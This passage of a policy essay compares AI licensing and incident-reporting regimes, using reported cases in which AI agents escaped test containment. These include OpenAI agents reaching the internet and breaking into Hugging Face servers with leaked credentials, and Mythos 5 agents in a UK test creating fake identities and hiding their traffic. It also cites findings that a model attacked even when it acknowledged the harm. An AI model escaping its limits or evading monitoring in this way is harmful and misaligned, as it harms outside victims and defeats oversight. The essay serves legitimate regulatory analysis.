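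The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. The tests were meant to run without access to the open internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online and looked for solutions to their assigned tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

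OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to one of the hacking tests, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, and it resumed testing two days later. The agents were online again on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

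On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The same outside account appeared in both companies' evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

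### Slow to notice, quick to stop

| Incident | Time before whoever ran the agent noticed | Time from noticing to stopping it | Time from noticing to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare website | Up to 54 days | Already over | At least 29 days |
| UK test | Up to three days | About an hour | Within a week |
| Hugging Face | About eight days | OpenAI began the same day | One day |

OpenAI and AISI could each end their own test runs at any time, but the victims couldn't switch the agents off. Hugging Face could lock them out of its servers, and the software maintainer could only refuse the code.

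A faster way to revoke a licence, or to halt a model centrally, would therefore have made little difference in these cases. OpenAI's staff had reason to stop their test on 27 June, and AISI's staff would have had reason to stop theirs on 25 July if they had been watching.

### What four licences might have changed

Whether a licence would have prevented any of these incidents depends on its conditions. Nobody had written those conditions, and it is easy to write the right ones after reading an incident report. The judgements below assume that each licence had sensible conditions and that the company or institute tried to obey them.

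| Regime | Medicare website | UK test | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Faster detection, if it required monitoring of internal agents | Little, unless it restricted who could run the model without filters | A good chance of stopping the tests in June |
| Approval of the model before release | Nothing | Some chance of revealing the behaviour earlier | Little, because the main model was never due for release |
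| Registration of the instance | Little | Some obstacle to creating fake accounts | Little, because the agents used other people's credentials |
| Licence for the operator | Much the same as a developer's licence | The best chance of prevention | Much the same as a developer's licence |

A developer's licence could have applied to OpenAI's laboratory as well as its products. If it had required the company to stop any test in which agents broke through their limits, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to end the test, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

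That might only have delayed the break-in. OpenAI responded to the more obvious failure on 5 July by closing the flaws it found, but the agents found another within days of the restart. A stronger condition would have required someone outside the testing team to approve the restart, based on evidence about how the agents had escaped and whether they could do it again.

A developer's licence could also have required OpenAI to monitor its internal agents as closely as its products. OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards would have flagged the conduct at Hugging Face as unsafe. The same monitoring might have found the Medicare breach in hours or days, but the agent took only about an hour, so OpenAI might still have been too late to prevent it.

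In the UK test, Anthropic had trained the model but AISI ran it. A developer's licence could at most have barred Anthropic from supplying models without filters to testers who lacked secure facilities. A government would probably have exempted its own institute from such a rule, or assumed that AISI met the standard.

### Approving a model that nobody plans to sell

If approval were required only before release, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never have needed it. One of the bills in Congress would require approval before a model's first internal use, but even that might have been too late. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs were already leaving one another messages through an internal system, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. To prevent this, a regulator would have had to approve the computers and network used for training, before there was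 a finished model to examine.

Approval could have helped more in the British case, because Anthropic was already supplying Mythos 5 to selected customers. The model misbehaved in 21% of runs at AISI. At that rate, an evaluator who ran a similar test 20 times would have had a 99% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in one run out of 35, the chance would have been about 44%. Both figures are rough. They treat the runs as independent, but some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some of the tasks incorrectly.

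The evaluator would then have had to decide whether to reject the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies. A standard strict enough to block Mythos 5 might therefore have blocked several of its competitors too.

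Testing for approval also creates risk. To find out what a model can do, evaluators remove its filters and set it hard tasks. AISI and OpenAI were both doing this when their agents went beyond their permitted limits. A law that required more of these tests would need rules for the laboratories that run them. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

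### Identifiers that the agents never showed

If every agent in the three incidents had been on a public register, with a code that led to OpenAI or AISI, Hugging Face could have identified the culprit immediately from the code, had the agents presented it. But they used Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked onto the internet, so they looked like those users to the company's systems. The agent in the British test invented identities and used a network that hides where traffic comes from. The Medicare agent got in through a flaw that required no account, so the website did not check its identity.

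An identifier helps a victim trace an agent only if the agent shows it, and an agent that is breaking in has no reason to. The developer could try to have its network automatically label all traffic from its agents. That might have worked in the Medicare case if the agent used OpenAI's ordinary connection to the web. It would have been less reliable at Hugging Face, because the agents bypassed OpenAI's network controls and sent some of their traffic through other companies' computers.

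A register might have helped more in the British case if GitHub, which hosted the software project, had required every new account to belong to a verified person or a registered agent. The fake identities would then have been harder to create. But stopping a few agents this way would have required the many people who contribute to software projects under pseudonyms to prove who they were.

Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually connected their investigations by comparing stolen credentials and an account the agents had used. A regulator could speed this up without numbering any agents. Because there are so few frontier laboratories, it could send each one the technical traces of an unexplained attack and require it to search its own records within a day or two. If officials had done this when Hugging Face informed law enforcement, OpenAI might have found its agents before the 19 July alert.

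### A licence for whoever runs the test

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in two of the incidents, so a separate operator's licence would have added little there. In the British test, the licence would have put the duty on AISI, which chose the task, opened the internet connection and could end the runs. It could have required AISI to have a specific reason for internet access and someone watching the agents as they worked. AISI adopted both measures after the incident, which is good evidence that they were practical.

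It is weaker evidence that a regulator would have demanded them in time. AISI is among the British government's leading experts on testing dangerous models, and would probably have helped write the licence conditions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A licence drafted a year earlier might have permitted the arrangement that failed.

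It can also be unclear who the operator is. Anthropic disclosed four other incidents that happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. If the partner made the mistake and Anthropic started the run, each could say that the other should have checked the connection. A licence for testing would need to make one named organisation responsible for confirming that the connection is closed before the agent starts.

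### Agents that cause harm before deployment

A law that takes effect when a company deploys an agent would not have covered either OpenAI incident, and probably not the British one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to some customers, but AISI's agents weren't serving any of them.

European law already has this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only after they place a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never reached the market. GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the requirement might still have covered a small part of the incident.

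An alternative is to require a licence once an agent can connect to the outside world. That would have covered the Medicare agent, which was supposed to be online, and AISI's agents. It would have missed the agents at Hugging Face, because OpenAI believed it had isolated them. To cover them, the requirement would have to depend on what the model can do, whether or not its developer intends to give it outside access. New York's registration rule is closer to this because it mentions developing a frontier model as well as deploying one, though registration alone wouldn't have secured OpenAI's test systems.

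A threshold based on hacking ability would exempt harmless experiments, but as usual with such thresholds, nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until the tests are under way. Developers would therefore have to take precautions whenever they expected a new model to be about as capable as the last dangerous one.

### The argument for a duty to report

A critic could say that the choice of licence doesn't deserve this much attention. If a law made companies report incidents promptly, victims could protect themselves and officials could learn what to forbid, whichever kind of licence included that duty.

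The Medicare case supports this argument. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's new law would have required it to inform Australia by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

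Fortune (2026) describes another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Prosecutors can subpoena documents, as Alabama's attorney general has done over the Hugging Face breach, but only once they know about an incident.

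A deadline for reporting completed break-ins would have done little to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on the day it connected its agents to the break-in. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to notify a regulator within 72 hours of the 27 June alert, the report would have arrived eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. However, the regulator might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI's staff did.

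Near misses are harder to define than break-ins, and a vague rule could overwhelm a regulator with reports. When Anthropic searched its past tests for incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The second scan found the four cases the company already knew about and no others as serious. A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it or enters someone else's system without permission, and it should not depend on injury. California's law already required incident reports in June, but its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have argued that the Medicare breach didn't qualify.

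Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to go further and require companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did. Outside experts could then check a company's explanation. The records would contain working methods for breaking into computers, so a company would need to fix the flaws those methods exploit and remove the most dangerous details before publishing.

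A reporting deadline starts to run only when the company knows of an incident, so a developer that never examined its agents' activity would never miss it. More openness won't fix this. The law must also require developers to examine that activity, and reports must go to someone who is ready to act. Even if OpenAI had written to Services Australia in August, the email might have waited in the same public mailbox. A government that demands reports within hours needs an office that reads them at night and on weekends and knows whom to call at each agency.

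The critic is right that the contents of a licence matter more than its name. A developer's licence without monitoring or reporting would have changed very little in June and July. But the choice of licence determines who has to report and when that duty begins. If the duty applied only to products on the market, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach. If it applied only to developers, AISI would not have had to report its own test. A duty on whoever runs the agent, during testing as well as in use, would have covered all three incidents.
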